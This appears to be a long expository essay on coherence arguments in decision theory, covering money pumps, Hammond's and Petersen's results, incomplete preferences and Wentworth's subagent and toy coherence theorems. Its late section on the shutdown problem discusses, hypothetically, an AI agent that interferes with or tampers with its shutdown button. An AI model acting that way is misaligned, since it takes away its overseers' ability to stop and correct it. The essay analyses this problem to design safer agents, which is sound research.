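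Gustafsson replies by asking how the agent sticks to the plan. If it acts against its own preference at the later choice, he thinks it is irrational, because its preferences already take account of everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, he counts that as a success for the argument, since the agent had to give up its original preferences. If adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate, it has an option that the original decision tree left out. We can add that option and attach a penalty large enough that the agent won't choose it.

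The agent might instead care about keeping to its plans, or about not being money-pumped. Gustafsson argues that this too is irrational, because the reasons for adopting the plan have lapsed by the time of the later choice and the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. When someone in an online discussion proposed that agents should take their past choices into account, Gustafsson answered that an agent can remember what it gave up, but that this gives it no reason to reject an option that is still available.

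The first reply, that it is irrational to act against a preference between the remaining options, comes close to assuming the point in dispute, because McClennen denies that such a preference always settles what to do. The last reply needs a standard for which concerns are rational, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. The resolute recruit keeps the same contract as the one who reasons backwards but saves $20, so he does better by his own preferences.

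It hardly matters for the coherence argument which of them is rational. Step 2 of that argument is the prediction that training, competition or self-modification will remove dominated behaviour from capable agents. Such a process could stop the loss either by removing the cycle in an agent's preferences or by leaving the cycle in place and making the agent stick to its plans.

### Exploiters who never arrive

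Another complaint is that an agent may never meet anyone who offers it these trades, which is partly why Demski preferred Wald's theorem. Gustafsson replies that whether you are rational should not depend on luck. In his view, if preferences would force you to act irrationally in some possible situation, however unlikely, they are irrational in every situation. He adds that the argument is not meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

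That position on rationality is consistent, but it makes the argument much less useful for predicting what training will produce, because training can only respond to losses that occur.

A third objection is that in some infinite series of offers, even sensible agents have only dominated plans to choose from. Suppose somebody offers you a dollar, then another, and so on without end. You may stop at any point and keep the money, but if you never stop, you must return it all and pay an extra dollar. Whenever you stop, stopping one offer later would have been better, and never stopping is worse than stopping at any point. Every plan is therefore dominated, even for an agent that simply prefers more money to less.

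Gustafsson answers that paying for what you could have kept is a sign of irrationality, but passing up a sure gain is not. Foresight also rules out accepting every offer, since you would see that doing so leaves you a dollar worse off. But the coherence argument is usually stated in terms of *dominated* strategies, and in that form it must exclude infinite problems like this one, where maximizing expected utility cannot prevent domination.

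### Hammond's theorem

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence without an exploiter. Peter Hammond, an economist, considered rules that name the acceptable options at every choice point of every finite decision tree. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary of the theorem, which the AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote and Hammond called very good. It lists three main premises:

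- **Consequentialism.** If two trees make the same consequences achievable, the rule leads to the same consequences in both, however different the trees look.
- **Consistency.** At each choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule covers every logically possible finite tree with consequences of the relevant kind.

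A rule satisfies all three if and only if it maximizes preferences that are complete and transitive and that satisfy both independence and a weakened form of Savage's sure-thing principle. Adding continuity gives expected utility. To derive subjective probabilities, Hammond must also assume that the agent's tastes don't depend on the state, that the same consequences are available in every state, and that there are at least three consequences the agent ranks differently from one another.

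Two decision trees show how independence follows from consequentialism and consistency. In the first, the woman from the earlier example chooses between a 2/3 chance of $1 million and a 1/3 chance of $3 million. In the second, a draw first leaves her with nothing with probability 1/3, and otherwise she chooses between a sure $1 million and a coin toss for $3 million. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so consequentialism requires her to end up with the same lottery in both. Consistency requires her to choose after the draw as she would if there had been no draw, so she must take the sure million. She must therefore choose the 2/3 chance of $1 million in the first tree, but she chooses the 1/3 chance of $3 million.

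Consistency is the decisive assumption here, because it extends her preference between the two simple options to the larger tree. Consequentialism alone lets her rank lotteries however she likes, provided that she then acts on a plan chosen at the start. The philosopher Isaac Levi recalls that Hammond opened his paper by calling it an "almost unquestioned" hypothesis that acts are valued by their consequences. A person can accept that hypothesis and still make Allais's choices, because she may care only about prizes and their probabilities.

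Consistency is very close to Gustafsson's separability, and a resolute agent rejects both for the same reason. An agent that reasons backwards satisfies consistency but violates consequentialism, because its results depend on the shape of the decision tree. Gustafsson constructs a tree in which such an agent pays a dollar, whereas Hammond rules out such agents by assumption.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, offers more motivation for his premises with an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to order it with a radio for $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. His choice depends on how he divides up the problem, and Savage thought the man had made an error. The example makes consistency attractive, but the man could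 become consistent by changing either choice, and he gains from consistency only if he thinks the second way of looking at the purchase is the right one.

The theorem has two further limits. First, it requires every chance event in a tree to have positive probability. If the draw in the second tree could never lead to the later choice, both options there would have the same overall result, so consequentialism would make both acceptable. By consistency, both would then be acceptable in every other setting, and the agent would be indifferent between everything. Second, completeness follows almost directly from Hammond's rule, because the rule always makes at least one option acceptable. As Grilo accepts in a comment, an agent that finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily looks the same as an agent that finds them equally good.

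### Omohundro's claim

Omohundro brought this style of argument into AI safety with his claim that an agent without vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent. The abstract of Omohundro (2007), *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, makes the stronger claim that self-improvement makes systems converge on an *architecture* that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

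A vulnerability, in Omohundro's sense, is a waste of resources by the agent's own standards. The agent that will not risk death for money has no vulnerabilities. It satisfies every axiom except continuity, so its best initial plan remains best at every later choice, and nobody can make it pay for what it already has. When it spends 50 cents to remove a tiny chance of death, it gets what it wants most. Yet no utility function represents its preferences. The absence of vulnerabilities therefore does not imply the full von Neumann–Morgenstern result without continuity as an extra assumption. A resolute agent with cyclic preferences is a second counterexample, since it can avoid wasting anything.

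Inferring an agent's architecture from its behaviour is a separate problem. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's argument, treats it as a key assumption that AI systems will seek to re-express their goals as a utility function, and traces this assumption to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The theorem gives no reason to think that an agent would benefit from writing down its utility function and consulting it.

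### Choosing a successor

A LessWrong post of April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, argues from succession instead of exploitation. Its stated aim is to argue for expected utility without starting from preferences or a utility function. In its model, an agent faces a scenario, an ordered list of lotteries with one for each available action, and responds with an action, possibly at random. The number of outcomes is finite, and the number of actions is fixed.

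The first axiom, also called consequentialism, is that the agent's response depends only on the list. This permits odd behaviour, such as always taking the first action. The second axiom, reflective stability, concerns a leader who must appoint a successor to face one of several scenarios with known probabilities. A successor is *valid* if, in every scenario, its actions would lead to the same lottery as the leader's own. If a valid successor is available, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall lottery as appointing that successor would.

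The main step of the proof shows that some agents face impossible demands. Take a leader that always chooses the first action, and two equally likely scenarios. In the first the actions yield an apple and an orange, in that order. In the second they yield an orange and an apple. The leader has two candidates:

| Candidate | First scenario | Second scenario | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (valid) | Apple | Orange | Even chance of either |
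| 2 | Apple | Apple | Apple for certain |

Now keep the first scenario but replace the second with one in which every action yields an apple, and change the candidates:

| Candidate | First scenario | New scenario | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange | Apple | Even chance of either |
| 2 (valid) | Apple | Apple | Apple for certain |

In both cases the leader sees the same list, an even chance followed by a certain apple. The first axiom requires it to respond the same way each time, but stability requires the even chance in the first case and the apple in the second, so no such agent can be stable.

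In general, if a stable agent could have shifted probability between outcomes in some direction in one scenario, it could not have shifted it in the opposite direction in any other. The separating hyperplane theorem, also used in the proof of Wald's theorem, then implies that all the directions the agent passes up lie on one side of a flat surface. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the utilities. The post also proves the converse, that every agent of the resulting kind is stable.

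The central argument looks sound, but the paper's title doesn't quite match its theorem. An agent that ranks lotteries by a single utility function can still face ties, and a stable agent must break them with a second utility function, then a third, and so on. The theorem therefore includes an agent that compares lotteries first by the chance of death and then by money, which violates continuity. It also excludes an ordinary expected-utility maximizer that breaks ties by taking whichever option comes first.

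The two axioms closely resemble Hammond's. Suppose the woman is the leader. Her successor will get nothing with probability 1/3, and otherwise will choose between a sure million and the coin toss. She would take the million herself, but she prefers the overall lottery that results from appointing someone who takes the coin toss, so she is unstable. This is Hammond's second tree with a successor in place of her later self. A resolute agent fails the first axiom, because its response depends on earlier plans as well as on the current list. Anyone who rejects consistency or separability has the same grounds for rejecting this theorem.

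The proof involves no loss, so it can't provide the first step of the coherence argument either. It does give a reason to think that other kinds of behaviour may not last, since an unstable leader can hand over to a successor that acts differently. The theorem doesn't establish whether a series of such successions would end, or where.

The post also concedes that people choose their own successors no more often than they meet money pumps. It suggests that something similar might apply to thinking, because an agent that settles on a plan before receiving new information is in effect choosing which agent it will be when the information arrives. The post lists several ways this comparison fails. For example, thinking can improve an agent's predictions, but in the theorem the probabilities of the scenarios do not depend on which successor the leader appoints.

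## The dispute over complete preferences

Most of the arguments so far, including Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms, rely on completeness. In 2023, Thornley argued that money pumps give little reason to expect complete preferences in advanced AI systems. He also claimed that the coherence theorems AI safety writers had been citing for about fifteen years do not exist.

### Thornley's case against coherence theorems

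Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that derives expected utility from avoiding dominated strategies, which is what step 1 of the coherence argument needs. None of the results he found cited under that name does this. The representation theorems and Cox's theorem do not mention dominated strategies; Cox's theorem shows that degrees of belief satisfying certain conditions behave like probabilities. Dutch book theorems constrain only credences, and Wald's theorem assumes complete preferences. Omohundro overlooks completeness in his derivation, and so mistakes any transitive ordering for a ranking of all the options.

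That leaves money pumps. Thornley would not call their conclusions theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent chooses. Rohin Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions. Both have a point, because a theorem can show that an agent with certain preferences will pay in a certain decision tree, but not that advanced AI systems will meet its conditions.

Shah offered his own small theorem. Suppose a function specifies how much an agent would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and nobody can profit by leading the agent through a series of moves that ends where it began. If the agent would pay to move from world A to world B, and from B to C, it must demand payment to move from C back to A. Thornley replied that the theorem rules out only cyclic preferences. Shah had already noted that completeness is built into the function, since it assigns a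 price to every move.

Shah then agreed that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, but he found the definition odd because a plain-English summary never lists every condition of a theorem. Thornley accepted that there is a theorem for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. They now agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about how serious a mistake earlier writers had made. A summary can reasonably leave out conditions that everybody accepts, but many economists and philosophers reject completeness.

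### The sweetening test

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options either because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it had an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not change that, in which case they have a preferential gap. A large enough improvement to one option will often close the gap, but need not. On this view, completeness doesn't follow from the fact that an agent offered X or Y has to end up with something. If the agent doesn't reliably pick either, it may have a preferential gap rather than be indifferent.

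Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg less a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but has a gap between B and each of them. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to give B the same utility as both A and A⁻ while giving A more than A⁻. An observer can tell a gap from indifference only by making one of the options slightly better or worse.

### The pump and the policy that defeats it

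The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book. The agent holds the egg and knows that two offers are coming:

1. It may swap A for B. If it refuses, it keeps the egg.
2. If it accepted the first offer, it may swap B for A⁻.

The agent has no preference against either swap, so it may accept both and end up with A⁻ when it could have kept A. But it can also refuse either offer without acting against any preference, whereas the recruit with cyclic preferences had to pay if he reasoned backwards.

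Thornley proposes a policy under which the agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg for the album, it refuses to trade the album for anything strictly worse than the egg.

The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes required the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley proves that it never does if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can reason by backward induction. Suppose the agent can take X or move on to a choice between Y and Z. It will move on only if at least one of Y and Z is not worse than X. To make the agent then act against a preference, the policy would have to forbid the option it prefers, say Y, because Y is worse than X, and leave it with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse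 than X. Both options would then be worse than X, so the agent would not have moved on.

Thornley says that the proof generalizes easily to larger trees, which is true if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose the agent is offered W, then X if it refuses W, then a choice between Y and Z if it refuses both. It prefers W to Y and X to Z, and has preferential gaps between all other pairs. It might turn down W because Z is not worse than W, and then turn down X because Y is not worse than X. The policy now forbids both remaining options, since Y is worse than W and Z is worse than X. To avoid this, the agent must check before each refusal that at least one remaining outcome is not worse than anything it will have turned down, which here would lead it to take X. A simpler method is to pick at the start an outcome that is not worse than any other in the tree and follow the path to it.

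The first assumption is necessary. Suppose an agent prefers P to Q and Q to R but has a gap between P and R, which violates transitivity without forming a cycle. A commenter pointed out that this agent might choose R over P, then pay a penny to exchange R for Q and another to exchange Q for P. The policy can prevent this only by making the agent keep R when it prefers Q. Thornley replied that an agent that foresaw the trades would have chosen P at the start, but added that he had become less convinced that foresight is a reasonable assumption for predicting advanced AI systems.

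The policy violates Gustafsson's decision-tree separability, because the choice between B and A⁻ depends on whether the agent once had A. But it doesn't make the agent act against its own preferences, which was Gustafsson's main complaint about resolute agents. He could still say that having given up the egg is no reason to reject A⁻, but the agent has no reason to accept A⁻ either, so letting an earlier refusal decide seems harmless.

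### Yudkowsky's challenge

In the comments on LessWrong, Yudkowsky offered Thornley the missing step. If an agent can't compare two goods, Yudkowsky would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and an agent with no preference either way should not object. Adding this step to Wald's theorem would give a coherence theorem. Thornley's policy answers the argument as stated, because an agent following it does object to the last swap.

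Yudkowsky then compared Thornley's reasoning to pointing at a rock. A rock avoids dominated strategies because it has no preferences, he argued, but that is no evidence about powerful agents. He asked for an example of something that steers the future effectively, doesn't look like an expected-utility maximizer, and isn't dominated. Thornley offered an agent of any power that has preferential gaps between A and B and between A⁻ and B. Wald's proof doesn't apply to such an agent, because the proof uses numerical losses as coordinates and the agent has none. Yudkowsky asked what the agent would actually do.

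The request is fair, because an agent that follows the policy ends up with A or B in Chang's tree, and an expected-utility maximizer could choose either. A better answer uses two choices. Let A⁺ be the egg plus a dollar and B⁺ the album plus a dollar. Offered A⁺, A and B, the agent may take A⁺ or B but never A. Offered A⁺, B and B⁺, it may take A⁺ or B⁺ but never B. An expected-utility maximizer that was willing to take either A⁺ or B in the first case would have to be indifferent between them, so it would always take B⁺ in the second.

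Other commenters defended the coherence argument differently, with one arguing that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, someone could build a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, which would often be simpler because it would not need a special rule. If training favours simplicity, this is a reason to expect it to favour complete preferences, but the reason does not depend on dominated strategies. Thornley accepted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected-utility maximizer. He disputed the claim that an agent with gaps will *later* turn into one under pressure from the theorems.

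### Petersen's choice rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed the policy into a formal rule and proved what it achieves. The rule requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better, so the preferences need not be transitive. Preferences meet this condition exactly when they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking.

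The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. The agent discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and then any plan that is exactly as good as a discarded one. It then picks a remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an earlier stage. This last condition serves the same purpose as Thornley's policy. It only breaks ties, so it never overrides a present preference.

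Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and its way of choosing never lets it accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. This definition addresses the objection, also made in reply to Thornley, that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money as well as by losing money.

If the agent knows the tree, keeps the same preferences and makes a new plan at each step, the rule leads it to an outcome that was acceptable from the start. This also holds when there are chance events, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version that uses backward induction works without that restriction. That version needs the memory condition, because without it backward induction can leave an agent with gaps in its preferences worse off than it needed to be.

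The proofs assume that the agent has precise probabilities and finitely many plans, but they do not limit the size of the tree. They therefore rebut Wentworth's suggestion that examples like Thornley's work only because small trees leave out most of the trades available in a large world. If the coherence argument allows agents to remember what they have turned down, they can avoid dominated strategies without having complete preferences.

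### Committees of utility functions

Economists had studied incomplete preferences long before. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that of all the axioms of utility theory, completeness was "perhaps the most questionable" (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He showed that, given suitable versions of the other axioms, some utility function agrees with every strict preference the agent has. The function also ranks options that the agent leaves unranked, so it doesn't show which options those are.

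Later theorems keep that information by using several functions at once. In 1986 Truman Bewley allowed an agent to have a set of priors and a single utility function. The agent prefers one act to another if it has higher expected utility under every prior. Bewley added an assumption of inertia, that the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok used a set U of utility functions for lotteries with known probabilities:

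L ≽ M if and only if EU(L) ≥ EU(M) for every utility function in U.

In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau let both beliefs and tastes vary. He dropped completeness from a version of Savage's framework in which acts lead to lotteries, and obtained a convex set of expected utilities in which tastes may depend on the state. At least one member of the set combines a single prior with a single utility function. To guarantee that every member does, he needed a stronger version of the axiom that keeps tastes independent of the state.

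Wentworth reached a similar representation in 2019 by thinking about trades. He considered systems with internal state, whose response to an offer can depend on what they already hold. Such a system might refuse to swap the egg for the album, and also refuse to swap the album for the egg with or without an extra dollar. In outline, the argument has four steps:

1. Place X above Y if the system would trade Y for X. If nobody can pump it, these trades do not form a cycle, so they give a partial order.
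2. Represent the partial order as what several complete rankings have in common. For the egg and the album, two are enough. One puts B above both A and A⁻, and the other puts B below both. They agree only that A is better than A⁻.
3. Treat each ranking as the utility function of a subagent with a veto. The system trades if at least one subagent gains and none loses.
4. The system then stops only where no available trade helps one subagent without harming another. Its position is Pareto-optimal for the subagents.

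The second and third steps are essentially the older representation. The condition on "every utility function in U" becomes a unanimous vote, and the veto in favour of what the system already holds is Bewley's inertia. The first step differs because Aumann and his successors began with preferences and imposed axioms on them, whereas Wentworth began with a system's trades and asked which patterns would survive exploitation. His interpretation is also new, since it suggests looking for several goal-directed parts in a system where others would look for one, but the argument establishes only that the system trades *as if* it had such parts.

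Wentworth's version also doesn't establish that the subagents have *expected* utilities. The four steps deal with sure outcomes, for which only the order of each ranking matters. Expected utilities require a principle like independence, which the absence of cyclic trades does not imply. The economists' older theorems assume it as an axiom.

### Whether a committee would complete its preferences

A committee of two subagents can miss a gain if it votes on each trade separately. Suppose it holds A, can swap A for B, and could then swap B for A⁺. Both subagents prefer A⁺ to A, but the one that ranks B last vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A. If the subagents look two steps ahead, they will agree to both swaps together.

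In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the same reasoning gives a committee a motive to remove the gaps in its preferences. Lederman's example of a consumer shows how. She wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled exchange rate between them. One trade gives her four apples for two oranges, written (4, −2). Another gives her four oranges for two apples, written (−2, 4). She has no preference between making either trade and keeping what she has, (0, 0).

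Now let one subagent count apples and another count oranges, and suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two trades comes up. If the subagents wait and vote, one of them will veto whichever trade appears, and the consumer will gain nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either trade, each expects to gain one piece of fruit:

½ × (4, −2) + ½ × (−2, 4) = (1, 1).

An agent that keeps this agreement acts as if it had an exchange rate, with an apple worth somewhere between half an orange and two oranges. More generally, if the subagents can randomize and can agree on a plan for every contingency, then any plan they could not jointly improve maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, as with the group of people in Demski's analogy with Wald's theorem. Once the weights are fixed, this sum ranks every pair of options, so the preferences it represents are complete.

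Wentworth and Lorell concluded that agents with gaps in their preferences play strictly dominated strategies unless they complete those preferences. Petersen denies this, and the fruit example shows that much of the disagreement is about what counts as completing them. Under Petersen's rule, the consumer may not plan to refuse both trades, because accepting both is better for each subagent. She may plan to accept both, to accept only the first, with an expected result of (2, −1), or to accept only the second, with (−1, 2). None of these three plans is better than another, so her preferences over plans still have gaps. However, whichever plan she picks, an observer could find an exchange rate at which that plan is best.

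### Lederman's impossibility results

The agreement is attractive only if each subagent values a gamble by its expected utility. Lederman doubts that a consumer with preference gaps should do so, because she will receive only one of the gamble's outcomes and prefers neither to what she has. Lederman turns this into an axiom, Negative Dominance: if an agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, it strictly prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Hardly anybody would dispute this for complete preferences, because if every outcome of the second lottery is at least as good as every outcome of the first, the first can't be better.

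With gaps, the axiom conflicts with independence. Suppose that the consumer values gambles in a single fruit by the average amount, and assume for now that she never accepts less of one fruit for more of the other. The proof uses four steps:

1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as (0, 0), and the same holds for oranges.
2. By independence, an equal chance of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) is also as good as (0, 0).
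3. Add four oranges to the second outcome and four apples to the last, which makes them (−4, 4) and (4, −4). By independence again, the gamble is now better than (0, 0).
4. Regroup the outcomes. An even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) involves only oranges, so it is as good as (4, −2). Likewise, an even chance of (0, 4) and (−4, 4) is as good as (−2, 4).

An even chance of (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is therefore better than (0, 0), although neither outcome is. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

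Lederman weakens the assumptions in several ways. The consumer need not value fruit linearly or be neutral about risk. Roughly, it is enough that she regards every gamble in a single fruit as exactly as good as some sure amount between its best and worst outcomes. She may also accept some trade-offs between fruits. In one version, two downward-sloping lines through her present position mark off the trades she regards as better or worse, and her preferences have gaps in the regions between the lines.

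The proof of that version contains a slip. Lederman says that suitable quantities exist for any two slopes, but his construction works only if one line is more than four times as steep as the other. It fails in the example he draws, where the slopes are −2 and −½ and one line is exactly four times as steep. The result still holds. With those slopes, (3, −2) and (−2, 3) are both gaps, and a longer chain of the same steps shows that an even chance of them is better than (0, 0).

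Lederman responds by giving up independence, and he proves that a theory with gaps, Negative Dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent. All the multi-utility representations of lotteries imply independence, so they give up Negative Dominance instead. The agreement between the apple and orange subagents also conflicts with Negative Dominance. A consumer who follows Negative Dominance doesn't prefer to sign it, and if she refuses, she can't end up with something worse than signing would have given her. Whether her refusal is dominated depends on whether we compare strategies by their expected results or by their results in each case, as it did for Demski's sure payoff of 2.

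Negative Dominance is awkward too, because it makes the consumer's attitude depend on whether she treats two coin tosses as one decision or two. Suppose she faces the coin toss twice and accepts whichever trade comes up each time. Half the time she will get one trade of each kind and end up with (2, 2), which she prefers to (0, 0). The axiom therefore allows her to prefer a pair of tosses but not a single one.

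Dropping independence also leaves open which other principles for gambles to keep. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which the album, and somebody adds a dollar to the left box. The left box then offers the same chances as the right, but each prize is better by a dollar. However the coin lands, though, the agent has no preference between the contents of the two boxes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the left box. Negative Dominance permits this preference because it compares every prize in one gamble with every prize in the other, and the egg with a dollar is better than the egg alone.

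### Open choices and settled plans

Petersen uses "trammelling" for the worry that an agent with gaps in its preferences will, over repeated choices, pick freely among fewer and fewer options until it behaves as though its preferences were complete. He argues that this does not happen when the agent can foresee its future choices or assign probabilities to them. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone the other way.

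If the agent later meets options it had never considered, its choices may narrow somewhat, but Petersen proves that this narrowing is limited. For example, if options fall into classes and the agent can compare only those in the same class, it always remains free to choose among the best options of different classes.

Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though its preferences were complete, so the narrowing happens all at once. His concern was the shutdown problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe this as the problem of designing an AI agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise does its work competently. Thornley's proposed solution gives the agent preference gaps between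 outcomes that differ in when it shuts down, so that it has no reason to spend resources on changing the time.

In the swap from A to B to A⁺, suppose that somebody presses the button in B and nobody does in A or A⁺. An agent that avoids dominated plans will not settle for A, so it reliably chooses B at the first step, despite the gap between A and B, because B can then be swapped for A⁺. A commenter argued that such an agent would sometimes interfere with the button. Petersen replied that his rule lets the agent finish with either B or A⁺ and gives it no reason to favour one of them. He agreed that the rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, and that Thornley's proposal adds further conditions. The theorems thus show that gaps need not lead to dominated strategies, but an agent can have gaps and still tamper with the button.

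Benavoli and colleagues solve their version of the problem by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, which violates continuity instead of completeness. They want to use incomplete preferences for a different purpose, learning what people prefer. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers. Someone who has to choose between answers she can't compare may choose differently next time, and a system that assumes complete preferences will treat her as irrational.

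In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues use this debate to argue more broadly that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. They also argue that developers could build tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but do not fit any overall utility function.

Wentworth eventually restated his question in terms of behaviour. Suppose an agent refuses to pay to have the button pressed or left alone, but does pay for better outcomes in either case. If it does this across enough pairs of outcomes, its choices will reveal a gap in its preferences. He wanted to know whether a highly capable agent that follows Petersen's rule could keep behaving this way. Petersen had not yet combined the rule with the rest of Thornley's conditions and could not give a definite answer.

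## Coherence read off from choices

Wentworth's final question about Petersen's rule was about what an observer would see an agent do. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) also started from an agent's behaviour, this time to study coherence in general. They asked when only a trivial goal could explain that behaviour.

### Values for final states only

The setting is deterministic. At each time step the agent observes the complete state of the world and takes an action, and the state and action together determine the next state. The process ends after a fixed number of steps. A policy specifies an action for every state at every time step. Each final state has a value, but earlier states and actions have no value of their own.

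If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal. The theorem concerns policies that are optimal *only* in this trivial case. For example, suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, but its policy is always to stay where it is. Wherever it started, it could have ended in any other state, so the policy is optimal only if all states are equally good.

According to Wentworth and Lorell, policies of this kind are exactly those whose choices show "inconsistent revealed preferences" that link all the final states. The proof uses dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best state the agent can move to next:

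V(S, t) = the maximum of V(S′, t + 1) over all states S′ reachable from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with the highest value within reach. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from two different states, and it moves to A from one and to B from the other. The first choice is optimal only if A is at least as good as B, and the second only if B is at least as good as A, so for the policy to be optimal, A and B must have equal value. If they are not final states, the final states that the policy reaches from them must have equal value too. If chains of such equalities connect all the final states, every final state must have the same value.

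For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell group together the final states whose values must be equal. They rank the groups so that whenever the policy chooses one group over another, the chosen group ranks higher, and they use each group's rank as its value. The policy is optimal for these values, which are not all equal if there is more than one group.

Take three final states A, B and C, and three states one step earlier, each of which gives the agent a different menu:

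| Menu | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B |
| A or C | A | C |

The first policy is optimal if the values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. The second requires V(A) ≥ V(B) ≥ V(C) ≥ V(A), so all three must be equal.

The second policy also shows that the word "exactly" is wrong under the post's definition of inconsistency. Wentworth and Lorell define an inconsistency as choosing A over B from one state and B over A from another. In the table, each pair of final states appears on only one menu, so the second policy has no such inconsistency, although it is optimal only for uniform values. Wentworth and Lorell probably meant to count cycles as inconsistencies too, because in the last step of the proof they describe a cycle between groups as another inconsistent preference.

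To repair this, we can say that a policy *favours* X over Y if it ends in X from some state from which it could have reached Y. If chains of these comparisons lead from every final state to every other, the policy is optimal only for uniform values. If no chain leads from some X to some Y, the policy is also optimal for the non-uniform values that give 0 to X and every final state a chain from X reaches, and 1 to all other final states, including Y.

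This condition is hard to meet. Suppose each menu in the table also includes a fourth final state D, in which the agent is destroyed, and the second policy never chooses it. The policy still cycles among A, B and C, but it is now optimal if A, B and C each have value 1 and D has value 0. An agent can therefore have cyclic preferences among nearly all outcomes and still count as maximizing something nontrivial.

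### The limits of the toy theorem

Wentworth and Lorell call the theorem a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. Letting chance affect what follows an action would be a small change. But if the agent could not observe the whole state, the proof would fail, because it would no longer make sense to assign values to earlier states. The agent might also use the state to store information for later. Wentworth and Lorell would like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities as well as its values, which this one does not do.

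The values it derives express only an order, the kind of utility the ordinalists accepted. The theorem therefore does not yield *expected* utility and can't supply step 1 of the coherence argument. It does extend to nearly optimal policies. If each of the second policy's choices may fall short of the best by up to ε, the values of A, B and C can differ by at most 2ε.

Wentworth and Lorell emphasize that they needed no trades, opponents or money pumps, but they didn't show that the agent loses anything by its own standards. Given any values that are not uniform, some other policy does better than the second policy from at least one starting state and no worse from the rest, but this is a loss only for an agent that has such values. An agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album may keep whichever it has without giving up anything it prefers.

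### Whether any behaviour maximizes something

Values attach only to final states because of an objection by Rohin Shah. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* breaks the objection into two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed.

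Shah proves the first premise by construction. At every step, give the agent one unit of utility if it does what its policy prescribes after that history, and none otherwise. No other behaviour earns more per step, so a robot that only twitches is a perfect utility maximizer. (The construction needs a small repair if the agent can affect how long it runs. A robot due to stop after five steps might deviate once, prevent the shutdown and earn more in total. Giving it nothing after its first deviation removes the incentive.)

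An agent can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms about lotteries, so this does not make the theorem empty. But in a world without chance, if outcomes are whole histories, an observer sees the agent choose one history over the others and never sees it face the same choice again, so nothing the agent does can be inconsistent. Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems, but he denies that the theorems support this prediction.

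Wentworth and Lorell accept the construction. They write that if the agent can receive rewards along the way, any policy is optimal for some rewards, because we can reward whatever it does by enough to outweigh the future. But they reply that coherence was always about utility "over some specific stuff", and that it restricts behaviour when this stuff is far from the decision. They compare it with an electric field, which can take any form if we can place charges anywhere, but only certain forms in a vacuum. In a footnote, they add that Shah knew his point was misleading in isolation and was using it to make a different point.

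The reply is correct, but it depends on how we describe the final states. If the description includes how the agent got there, then "A, reached from the first menu" and "A, reached from the third menu" are different final states, as are the two versions of B and of C. No final state then appears on two menus, so we can assign values that make all the second policy's choices best. The same is true whenever different paths never lead to the same state. The theorem therefore excludes behaviour only if paths merge and the agent doesn't care which one it took.

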